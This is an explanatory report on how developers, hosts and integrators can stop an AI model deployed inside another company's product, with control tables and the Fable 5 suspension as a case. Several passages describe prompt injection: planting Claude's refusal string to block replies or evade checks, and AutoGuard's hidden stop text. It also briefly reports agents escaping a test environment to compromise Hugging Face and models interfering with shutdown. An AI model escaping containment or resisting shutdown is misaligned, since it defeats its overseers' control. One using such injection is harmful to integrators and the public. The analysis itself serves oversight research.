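# Whether a developer can shut down an AI model built into someone else's product

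## Who runs a deployed model, and what shutting it down can mean

Large AI models often reach people inside products that other companies build, host and operate. A clerk at an insurance company may use a model all day without knowing which company trained it, and that company may not know that the clerk's employer exists. When such a model misbehaves, public debate turns to whether somebody has a "kill switch". *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) explained that kill switches come in different types and levels, and that the one US legislators had in mind would disable or throttle several technical processes. Which company controls those processes depends on where the model runs and who built the software around it.

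The organisation that trained a model may be able to stop it from running even if it has no way to send the model instructions, just as a telephone company can disconnect a line without speaking to anyone on it.

### Model, running copy, system and product

The models at issue are neural networks, which are very large sets of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, explains that these strengths are called weights and that training adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. After training, the weights are a file that a company can copy, move or delete. Anyone with a usable copy and enough computing power can run the model. Running it to turn an input into an output is called inference.

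An operator runs a model by loading its weights into the memory of specialised processors. Many copies of a popular model run at once across many machines, and each copy may answer requests from unrelated customers. If the operator switches one copy off, the weights stored on disk are unchanged, and the other copies keep answering requests and usually take over its traffic.

A model alone is of little use to a customer. The Safety Report illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes the same distinction. Under the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system, but it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission applies this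 distinction to AI agents, in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

The customer buys a product, meaning a system with a name, a price and a contract. The same model can be part of thousands of products, and one product can use several models. Taking one product off the market therefore leaves the model running in all the others. If the model itself is shut down, the product may still work by using a different one.

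The distinction between a model and a system has legal consequences. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that laws like the EU AI Act try to give the provider of a model different duties from the provider of a system, but that terms from earlier machine learning fit today's language models badly. A duty to be able to stop "the model" can fall on a different company than a duty to be able to stop "the system".

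### The parties between training and use

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The host is the organisation whose computers run it. A developer that rents machines but decides what runs on them counts as its own host, although the machines' owner can still turn them off. The integrator builds the model into a product by writing a wrapper, the software that assembles the model's input and controls what happens to its output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, and the user is the person who interacts with it.

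Other sources divide the supply chain differently. In European law, a "downstream provider" is roughly an integrator. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, describes it as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for a company that adapts a trained model to a specific use, which is an integrator's work, but under the EU AI Act a deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) has a longer list of roles, which separates compute providers, hosting services, model adapters and application developers. A statement that "the deployer" must be able to halt a system can therefore refer to different companies, depending on the source.

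One organisation can fill several of these roles, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes. OpenAI both trained GPT-5 and built ChatGPT, so it is fairly simple to say who can stop the model there. This is harder when different organisations fill the roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain or has a complete picture of how it works. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone combines the model with particular tools and software. A developer may therefore be able to shut down a model without knowing what else will stop working.

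### One request through a claims tool

In an invented example, a software company sells a claims-handling tool to 200 insurers. The software company is the integrator, the insurers are the deployers, and the clerks who process claims are the users. The integrator has 200 contracts with insurers but only one account with the host. Clerks never write to the model, because the tool gives them only a button labelled "Assess claim". The developer did not design the tool, sends it no messages and does not follow its work.

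When a clerk presses the button, the wrapper collects the claim form, the policy wording and the repair estimate. It adds the integrator's standing instructions, written months earlier, for the model to compare the estimate with the policy, recommend an amount and draft a letter. The wrapper attaches a credential, a secret key that identifies the integrator's account, and sends everything over the network to the host.

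The host's software checks that the key is valid and the account is within its limits, then passes the text to whichever running copy of the model is free. That copy performs inference, and the host returns the output to the wrapper. If the output contains a recommended amount, the wrapper writes it into the claims file. If it contains a request for the claimant's earlier claims, the wrapper runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything to the host for another round. After a few rounds, the clerk sees a figure and a draft letter.

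In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez emphasizes the role of the wrapper, the conventional software that carries out a model's requests. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a program with access to the account sends the email. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop that program, whatever the model produces.

### What a running model depends on

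The claims tool can use the model only while five things are in place:

- A usable copy of the weights. Deleting one copy stops only the machines that rely on it.
- Computing power, meaning the processors and the electricity that feeds them. Switching them off stops the model for every customer whose requests those processors answer.
- Credentials. If the host revokes the integrator's key, the tool's requests fail while everyone else's go through. The wrapper also holds keys to other services, such as an insurer's payment system; revoking one of those leaves the model running but blocks the payments.
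- A network connection between wrapper and host, which the operator at either end can block.
- The wrapper itself. If the integrator turns it off, nothing calls the model on the insurers' behalf.

Whoever controls one of these can stop the tool from using the model, without the model's cooperation or any means of giving it text. This control is practical, and the party that has it may not be the one with the legal rights. A developer may own the rights to weights stored on another company's machines but have no means of deleting them. Perez likewise finds that in agentic AI generally, the actor with legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical capacity to do so.

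A party outside the chain can sometimes stop part of the activity too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could close its own systems to the agents but did not control the computers they ran on.

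Perez counts six places at which somebody can halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. He finds that none gives a complete stop. If the model stops answering, the program may still carry out the instructions it already has. If one tool becomes unavailable, the program may retry or find another way to do the task. If its server goes down, somebody can restart it elsewhere. No halt undoes what the agent has already done, such as a payment that has left the insurer's bank.

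*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger dangers, also distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. But it accepts that switching off a model on known infrastructure is often a practical and effective safeguard. That seems right for the claims tool. If the host refused the tool's requests, it would stop assessing claims within moments, assuming the integrator has no second model ready. The remaining problem would be half-finished claims.

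### Four meanings of shutdown

People use "shutdown" to mean at least four different acts, and a company that can do one may be unable to do another.

The narrowest kind of shutdown is ending one task. For example, a clerk cancels the assessment of a single claim, and the wrapper sends the model no further requests for that claim. This works only if the integrator built a cancel function that halts the wrapper rather than just closing a window on the clerk's screen. A host could also stop the request in progress, but it would first have to find it among all the others.

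A wider step is to cut off one customer. The host refuses every request that carries that customer's credential and keeps serving everyone else. This access cut-off ends a product's use of the model without sending the model anything. In the claims example, the host has one customer, the integrator, so revoking the integrator's credential stops the tool at all 200 insurers. To cut off a single insurer, the host would need the integrator either to do it or to mark each request with the insurer it came from.

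Withdrawing a model version everywhere means every host stops offering it to anyone. Companies routinely do this with old models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that apply while a model is in use, cites OpenAI's published procedure, which gives customers notice by email and a transition period. A withdrawal can also be abrupt. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic then restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July. It could do this because withdrawing a model leaves its weights intact.

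In the broadest sense, shutting down a model means making every copy unusable. Somebody would have to delete or disable each copy of the weights, including backups, or deny every holder the computing power to run them. That requires knowing where all the copies are. This is not possible for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The Safety Report states that such models cannot be recalled once released.

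Published lists of stopping measures do not always cover copies of a model that run outside the vendor's platform. *Beyond Training* describes an off-switch with four settings: slowing a customer's access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version, and terminating the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer some parts of this off-switch. Terminating a platform would be drastic for its customers, but it would stop only the copies on that platform.

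Article 3 of the EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a system from recalling it. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while "recall" covers taking out of service, or disabling, a system that deployers already have. An insurer could therefore keep running a system that its supplier had withdrawn. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, is less precise. It lists "shut down" alongside stopping inference and ending user access but does not define it.

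How the model reaches the customer largely determines which of the four acts a developer can perform. The EU Act mentions supply through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another's, as well as direct download and physical copies. With an API, the weights stay on the host's machines, whereas a download or physical copy gives them to the recipient. For the claims tool, the three usual hosting arrangements divide the dependencies as follows.

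| What the tool depends on | Model on the developer's own servers | Model hosted by a cloud company or government contractor | Model on the customer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights in use | Developer | Host | Customer |
| Computing power | Developer, or its landlord | Host | Customer |
| Credentials that admit requests | Developer issues and revokes them | Host issues and revokes them | Customer issues and revokes them |
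| Network connection | Developer at one end, integrator at the other | Host at one end, integrator at the other | Customer, often on an internal network |
| Wrapper | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator or customer, depending on who operates it |

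## Sending a stop instruction to a model inside a product

A stop instruction is a message telling a model to stop. A running model receives only what software places in its input, and inside a product that software is usually the integrator's wrapper. The developer of the model in the claims tool would therefore normally need the integrator's help to send it any message.

### How a wrapper fills the model's input

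Salesforce sells software to sales and customer-service departments. Its *Follow the Response Journey* describes how its wrapper prepares a request, using the example of an employee working on a customer's case. The wrapper starts from a prompt template, a prewritten text with blanks. It fills the blanks from records held by the employee's company and adds relevant help articles. It then masks personal information, adds security guardrails and passes the finished text through a gateway to another company's model.

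Each blank in a template has a fixed source. In an example from Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023), a query for the tasks linked to a contact fills one blank, and recent orders fetched from outside systems fill another. The reply also passes through the wrapper, which restores the masked details before anyone reads it, according to Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking*. Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* notes that masking is currently disabled for at least some uses, but the wrapper controls the text either way. Salesforce's policy is that outside model providers such as OpenAI retain none of the prompt data, so a developer in that position could not go back and read the requests that led to a problem.

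The claims tool's wrapper works the same way, with slots for text from the integrator, the insurer, the claimant and the garage that estimated the repair. It has no slot for the developer's text and doesn't check whether the developer has sent any. A claimant can therefore reach the model more directly than the developer can, for example by typing "stop processing claims" into the box for describing the accident.

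The developer influenced the model through training. But that training ended before the model went into the product, so the developer cannot use it to communicate a decision made today.

Even if the developer got a message in, perhaps inside a document that the wrapper retrieves, such as a claims file, the model might well disregard it. In its published guidance for Claude models, Anthropic writes that it will typically not interject in conversations. Claude should assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that it is. It should also treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands it must follow. Anthropic does ask Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, but a model can't tell a genuine request from a forged one when both are ordinary text in a claims file.

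### What a delivered instruction would stop

Even if a stop instruction reached the model and the model complied, the instruction would stop very little, because each call to a model is separate. Anthropic's documentation describes its main programming interface as stateless by default, which means that the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. That history is the model's only record of earlier exchanges, and it may be inaccurate because Anthropic allows callers to include "replies" that Claude never wrote.

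If the model in the claims tool obeys an instruction to stop, it ends only that reply. The clerk sees a refusal or an error and presses the button again, or moves on to the next claim. The wrapper then assembles a new input from the same template, which contains no record of the instruction. If ten clerks at each of the 200 insurers are assessing claims, there are 2,000 conversations, and a message in one does not reach the other 1,999.

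Anthropic is testing an exception called message threads, in which its servers keep the conversation and the caller sends only new content. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. A stop instruction could persist until the thread expires, but the wrapper can open a new thread at any time.

An agent makes many calls during one task. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the rounds of tool requests and results continue until the model produces a message marked as the end of its turn. A model that obeys a stop instruction can therefore end a long task early by ending its turn, but it cannot prevent the program from starting another task.

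### Adding text or blocking requests on the developer's own servers

A developer that hosts its own model can add instructions to the model's input. OpenAI labels every message in a conversation with a role: "system" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" for messages from the company building the application (the integrator), "user" for messages from the end user, and "tool" for the output of programs. System messages outrank the integrator's instructions, while tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. OpenAI may add system messages to API requests, and integrators may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

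The amount of text a developer adds varies with the product. Anthropic writes and periodically revises the standing instructions for Claude in its own web and mobile apps, but Anthropic's *System Prompts* states that these updates do not apply to the company's API. The integrator writes the standing instructions for a product built on the API.

Only the host can add a stop instruction after a request has left the integrator's wrapper, and the integrator cannot filter it out. A rogue employee or an intruder on the host's systems could abuse this access to change how thousands of products behave, and the integrators would see only odd results. When an organisation other than the developer hosts the model, that organisation controls the model's input, so the developer cannot add the instruction itself.

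A host that can add text to the claims tool's requests can also refuse them. Adding "decline this request" to every call would deal with the problem of separate calls, but refusing the requests is simpler and does not rely on the model. However, refusing a request leaves the claim at whatever stage it had reached. A better reason to add text is that it could tell the model to make no further payments, say which steps it has completed and ask the clerk to take over.

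The host can also run a classifier, a separate program that examines text going into or out of a model and blocks text it classifies as forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's classifiers can stop a reply while the model is still producing it. The integrator's software then receives a marker that the request was refused, along with a category such as "cyber". Anthropic tells integrators to remove or reword the part of the conversation that caused the refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. It also recommends retrying the request on another Claude model, which its servers can do automatically for most models. A refusal is returned as a successful response, so an integrator that checks only for errors will not notice it.

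The host decides what the classifier blocks, but anyone who can put suspicious text into the input can trigger it. In the claims tool, a claimant could try to stop a claim from being assessed by pasting in text that looks like a request for hacking tools. The integrator cannot switch the classifier off, but it can remove the text or send the work to a different model.

A classifier can cut off a model's reply without relying on the model to follow an instruction. Using one to stop a product is therefore more like refusing a request than sending an instruction. If a host set the classifier to block everything from one customer, that customer would effectively lose access.

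### A signal that forces a refusal

A developer could also prepare a model in advance to refuse whenever a set signal appears in its input. The closest commercial example was a test string for Claude. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave integrators a long string of capital letters and digits to send as a prompt when testing how their software handled a refusal. Anthropic listed the string in its documentation on classifier refusals, so it probably triggered software around the model rather than a behavior the model had learned. The effect on a product was the same, because a request containing the string got no answer.

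Since the string was public, anyone could use it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists form fields, documents that a wrapper retrieves, tool output and shared chats as places where an outsider could plant it. If the wrapper stored the conversation and sent it again with each request, one planted string could block every later reply until somebody removed it. A customer could also use the string to escape an automated check by making the model refuse whenever it examined that customer's activity. Frichette notes that the technique turned up in malware.

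*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, describes one such case. Somebody put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and each session that fetched the page ended at once, but new sessions kept starting on schedule. If the account is accurate, the string stopped those sessions without shutting down the agent, because the scheduler that launched them never read the string.

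Some people put the string on their websites to keep Claude away. *Blocking Claude* found that the string ended conversations in which Claude read the page, but only when the string was inside a particular kind of formatting tag. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so a newly added string might have no effect for a while.

Wrappers could easily block the string by deleting it from user input, retrieved documents and tool output before assembling the prompt, as Frichette advised integrators to do. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its systems so that the string no longer worked, and the current documentation does not mention it.

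A secret signal known only to the developer would be harder to abuse, at least at first. But the developer would still need a way to send it to the model, and the first use would leave it in the logs of every wrapper it passed through, where others could copy it. Unlike a classifier, a signal trained into the weights would go wherever the weights go, including to a customer's own hardware. But the customer controls all the input to that copy and can train the copy further to ignore the signal, so a trained stop signal is most useful when whoever holds the weights would have been willing to turn the model off anyway.

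### Stop text that an agent finds on its way

An agent that browses the web reads text written by strangers, so someone outside the supply chain can send it instructions. Lee and Park (2025), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-Based LLM Agent*, tested whether a website owner could use this to stop an agent sent by a malicious user. They hid a passage in a web page's code, where an agent reading the page would see it but human visitors would not.

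A passage that only tells the agent to stop works poorly. Lee and Park tested one that posed as a system message and told the model to refuse, and it stopped GPT-4o in 0.91% of trials in which the agent was collecting personal data. A legal warning stopped it in 6.36%. Developers train models to follow safety rules as well as to carry out requests, but a malicious user can get around the rules by disguising the request, for instance as a security exercise. Lee and Park's own method, AutoGuard, uses a hidden passage to counter the disguise. The passage describes what the agent is doing as harmful, so that the model's safety training leads it to refuse.

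AutoGuard uses trial and error to find wording that makes an agent stop. GPT-5 writes a passage, a test agent built on GPT-4o reads it while carrying out a malicious request, and a third model judges whether the agent refused. After two failures, GPT-5 rewrites the passage based on what went wrong. After three successes, the process moves on to the next request. Lee and Park tested the finished passages with one direct request and ten disguised ones, each repeated ten times, in three scenarios on mock websites. AutoGuard's passage stopped GPT-4o in 89% of the personal-data trials, whereas agents almost never stopped when the page had no passage.

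Lee and Park also tested Claude 3, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3 and Llama stopped nearly every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped in only 5.45% of the trials in which the agent was looking for security holes. Lee and Park then tested the passages on four further agents. Usage limits restricted them to ten direct requests per scenario for ChatGPT agent, a finished OpenAI product.

| Agent | Collecting personal data | Writing divisive replies to news | Looking for security holes |
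|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 100% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 13.6% | 93.6% |
| ChatGPT agent | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Lee and Park's summary gives a success rate of around 90% for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5's three figures average only 63%. The results for ChatGPT agent matter more for products. OpenAI had built it to detect instructions planted in web pages, which attackers also use to hijack agents. It sometimes mistook the stop text for such an attack, paused and asked the user whether to continue. A malicious user would say yes. Better protection against hijacking makes an agent less responsive to a stranger's stop text, and developers have strong commercial reasons to improve that protection. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may overstate how well the method works on later models if those are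 better at ignoring planted text.

Anyone who controls a page or document that an agent reads can use this method. The agent's operator can strip out hidden text, but Lee and Park assumed the operator did not know it was there. They suggest scattering copies through a page's comments and metadata to make filtering harder. The method can also be used against agents that are not malicious. For example, a garage could hide text describing claims assessment as unlawful surveillance in its repair estimate, hoping that the tool would refuse to assess the claim and a hurried clerk would approve the full amount.

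The developer of the model in the claims tool would gain little from planting a stop instruction in the material the model reads. The tool does not browse the web, and its documents come from insurers, claimants and garages, so the developer would have to get the instruction into their paperwork.

### Compliance and withdrawal

For a stop instruction to halt the claims tool, someone must have a way to send it, the wrapper must let it through, and the model must accept it as legitimate and act on it. After that, either the wrapper must not call the model again or the sender must repeat the instruction on every call. The model's compliance is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee. In tests, some models have interfered with instructions to shut down.

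Withdrawing one of the model's dependencies, such as the integrator's key, does not require the model's cooperation, and it blocks every retry as well as the first request. A model with tools that reach the relevant systems might still act beforehand to prevent the withdrawal, but the model in the claims tool can only request claims records from the wrapper and return text.

Someone who can send input to a model can't necessarily switch it off. For example, a website owner may be able to make an agent give up a task without controlling the servers that run the agent's model.

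## Cutting off a model that runs on its developer's servers

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse any request sent to it. Stopping a single user is harder, because the developer may only be able to cut off the whole product that person is using.

### Measures short of a full shutdown

The idea that a developer should prepare several responses, and not only a switch that turns off the whole model, goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report addresses the concern that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after a model is in use. It proposes a framework modelled on incident response, the routine that computer-security teams follow when something goes wrong, with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Emergency shutdown is one of a range of "deployment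 corrections" that a developer could carry out.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, lists measures a developer can take, alone or in combination: restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a capability or feature, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper adds that the developer needs continuous logging and monitoring, and thresholds for deciding when to act.

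Later proposals, such as the off-switch in *Beyond Training* and the AI Kill Switch Act, also rank measures by severity. But a restriction on one user works only if the developer can tell that user apart from everyone else, and the developer often can't when the model is inside someone else's product.

### From the key check to the processors

Before running a model, the host typically checks the request's API key, account, region and rate limit, screens its content with a classifier, and checks the name of the model requested. Hosts arrange these checks in different ways. A request that passes them still needs a processor that is free to run the model.

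Revoking a key stops all software that uses it, usually within seconds or minutes. The delay occurs because a large host has many servers, and each may keep a temporary record of recently approved keys to avoid checking a central database every time. A server that has the revoked key on record continues to accept it until the record expires. The customer can usually create a new key in its account settings, so revocation alone is a poor way to stop a customer, though it works well when a key has been stolen.

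Suspending the account disables all its keys and prevents the customer from creating more. Suspension takes effect about as fast as revoking a key. A determined customer might still open another account under a different name or buy access from a reseller, a company that sells access through its own account.

A region block refuses requests that seem to come from a particular country. The developer typically judges this from the network address that sent the request or from the customer's billing address, and can block another country in minutes. When the model is built into another company's product, however, the network address is that of the integrator's server. If the integrator runs the claims tool from Ireland, a request from a clerk in Brazil appears to the developer to come from Ireland.

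A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given period. Lowering the limit slows a product down as soon as the servers receive the new number, and a limit of zero is the same as a block. Rate limits are useful when the harm grows with volume, as when a tool sends thousands of misleading letters, but they do little when a single answer is dangerous.

Of these controls, only a classifier depends on what a request is about. A running classifier acts on each request immediately, but building one for a new problem takes longer. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a newly reported way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and had it ready within 18 days of the US government's order to restrict the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and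 debugging requests more often than before. Some of these errors are deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Each request also names the model it is for, so a developer can withdraw a model by rejecting requests that name it. OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests for those models after that date will return an error. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, stop working on the same day.

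For some withdrawals, Google automatically redirects requests to a newer model instead of returning an error. It set 1 December as the date to start doing this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The product keeps working, and the integrator may notice only when the answers or the bill change. This is convenient for a routine retirement, but a developer that wanted to stop what a product was doing would have to return an error.

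Finally, the developer can take away the computing power by unloading the weights from the processors or switching the machines off. Developers normally do this after removing the model's name. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, it said that retiring old models frees computing power for newer ones. In an emergency, switching off the processors would work even if an intruder had taken over the software that checks keys and names. It would also end answers in progress, which revoking a key normally does not. Bringing the model back would take longer than restoring a key, because the operator would have to reload the weights.

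### What the developer knows about a product's users

The developer knows which account sent a request, which key it used, what network address it came from and who pays the bill. For the claims tool, all of this information describes the integrator, and none of it identifies the insurer or the clerk.

The developer may learn more from the text of the requests, if it keeps it. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the claims tool, a policy document might include the insurer's name, but the wrapper may mask that name, and two insurers might use the same standard policy wording. The text could therefore help an investigator work out which insurer was responsible, but it would be a poor basis for blocking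 requests automatically.

The developer can see less if the integrator buys access through a reseller. The developer's customer is then the reseller, and the claims tool's use of the model is mixed in with that of every other product the reseller supplies. Revoking the reseller's key would stop all of these products.

The integrator can fix much of this by using a separate key for each insurer, or by labeling each request with a code for the insurer it came from. The code can be random, so the developer can block an insurer without learning its name. Some integrators may still object, because the developer could tell from the codes how many customers they have and how much each one uses the model.

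The integrator assigns these codes, so if it wanted to keep a blocked insurer as a customer, it could give that insurer a new code, and the developer would see what looked like a new insurer. The developer could threaten to suspend the integrator's whole account, which may be enough to get the insurer removed, since the integrator would risk losing its 199 other customers.

### Stopping one insurer out of 200

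Suppose one of the 200 insurers starts using the claims tool to write letters rejecting valid claims. The integrator uses a single key and sends no customer codes. The developer learns about the letters from a journalist and wants to stop that insurer. If the integrator has no fallback model ready, the developer's options have these side effects.

| Control | Effect on the other 199 insurers | Effect on the developer's other customers |
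|---|---|---|
| Revoke the integrator's key | They lose the tool | None |
| Suspend the integrator's account | They lose the tool | None, though the integrator's other products on that account stop too |
| Block a region | They lose the tool if the wrapper runs there | Those whose requests come from the region lose access |
| Lower the rate limit | They get slower service | None |
| Add a classifier for rejection letters | Some of their legitimate letters fail | Some of their letters fail too, if the classifier covers everyone |
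| Withdraw the model's name | They lose the tool | Everyone using that model loses it |
| Switch off the processors | They lose the tool | Everyone those processors serve loses access |

The classifier comes closest to addressing the problem, but it would have to tell unfair rejections from fair ones, which can depend on facts that are not in the letter. The rate limit is hardly more precise. If the tool normally sends 50 requests a second and the developer cuts it to 5, all 200 insurers compete for those 5. If the offending insurer has an average share of the traffic, it sends only one request every four seconds, so it could continue at its usual pace if its requests happened to arrive first.

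Suppose the developer revokes the key and the change takes 60 seconds to reach every server. At 50 requests a second, the servers could let through up to 3,000 more requests if every server accepted the key until the last moment, or about 1,500 if the change reached them at an even rate over the minute. If each answer takes ten seconds, about 500 are already in progress when the developer revokes the key, and those will normally finish too.

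Most of these late answers are harmless. If the offending insurer has an average share of the traffic, only about 15 of the 3,000 belong to it, and the rest are ordinary work for insurers that have done nothing wrong. The greater harm comes afterwards, because for each hour the key stays revoked, the developer blocks about 900 requests from the offending insurer and 179,100 from the others.

The developer could instead ask the integrator to disable that insurer's access in the wrapper. If this took two hours, the insurer would get about 1,800 more answers and the other insurers would notice nothing. Asking the integrator seems better when the problem is unfair letters, which the insurer can still correct. If somebody had hijacked the insurer's access and was using the model to attack a hospital's computers, two hours would be too long, and cutting off all 200 insurers would be easier to defend.

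If each insurer had its own code, the developer would not face this choice. It could block just the one code, and about 15 more requests would get through during the same 60-second delay.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's June 2026 order required more precision than Anthropic's controls could provide. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse.

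Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the model with senior officials. Concerns about unauthorised Chinese access also reportedly contributed to the government's decision.

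*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis, describes the two sides' disagreement about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique gave access to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, though the company ran this test itself and had an interest in the result.

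The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic, it ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the department had issued a directive covering foreign nationals.

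None of Anthropic's controls could sort people by nationality. A region block would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Account records would not have helped much either, because a product's account belongs to a company whose staff and customers may have many nationalities. To apply the order to the claims tool, Anthropic would have needed the nationality of every clerk at 200 insurers. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

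Rozenshtein notes that both models were gone within hours. The withdrawal extended to copies sold through cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers Claude models to its customers through a service called Bedrock. *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site Pingoru, preserves a notice that AWS posted at 9:26 pm Eastern Time, about four hours after the letter arrived. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The time of the notice is only a rough guide to when access ended.

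The evidence for the other cloud companies is less direct. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that customers had lost Fable 5 on all three. On Bedrock, at least, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to act, so the speed of that withdrawal depended on Amazon's cooperation as well as Anthropic's own controls.

The government did not publish the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export controls, using a type of letter that can immediately require one company to have a licence. He considers model weights the clearest fit for those rules. An order limited to the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem, and would hardly have affected customers, who never receive the weights. Whether using a model remotely counts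 as an export is much less clear. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the existing rules plainly covered such access.

Access came back in stages. In a second letter, dated 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. A list of approved organisations is much easier for a developer to enforce than a rule about nationality, because Anthropic can match each organisation to an account.

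The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had built its new classifier. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform and apps worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. At first, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it. Mythos 5 had returned to some US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners.

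Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Part of the disruption came from how the government framed the restriction. An order to block the technique that Amazon had found would have required a classifier. But Anthropic needed up to 18 days to build one, and officials who believed the model was a working cyber weapon would not have wanted to leave it running in the meantime.

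### OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor involved a single integrator. Cursor is a program for writing software that offers models from several developers. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind it on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's reason, given in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), was that it could not be confident that the new owner would keep to its terms of service. It claimed that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

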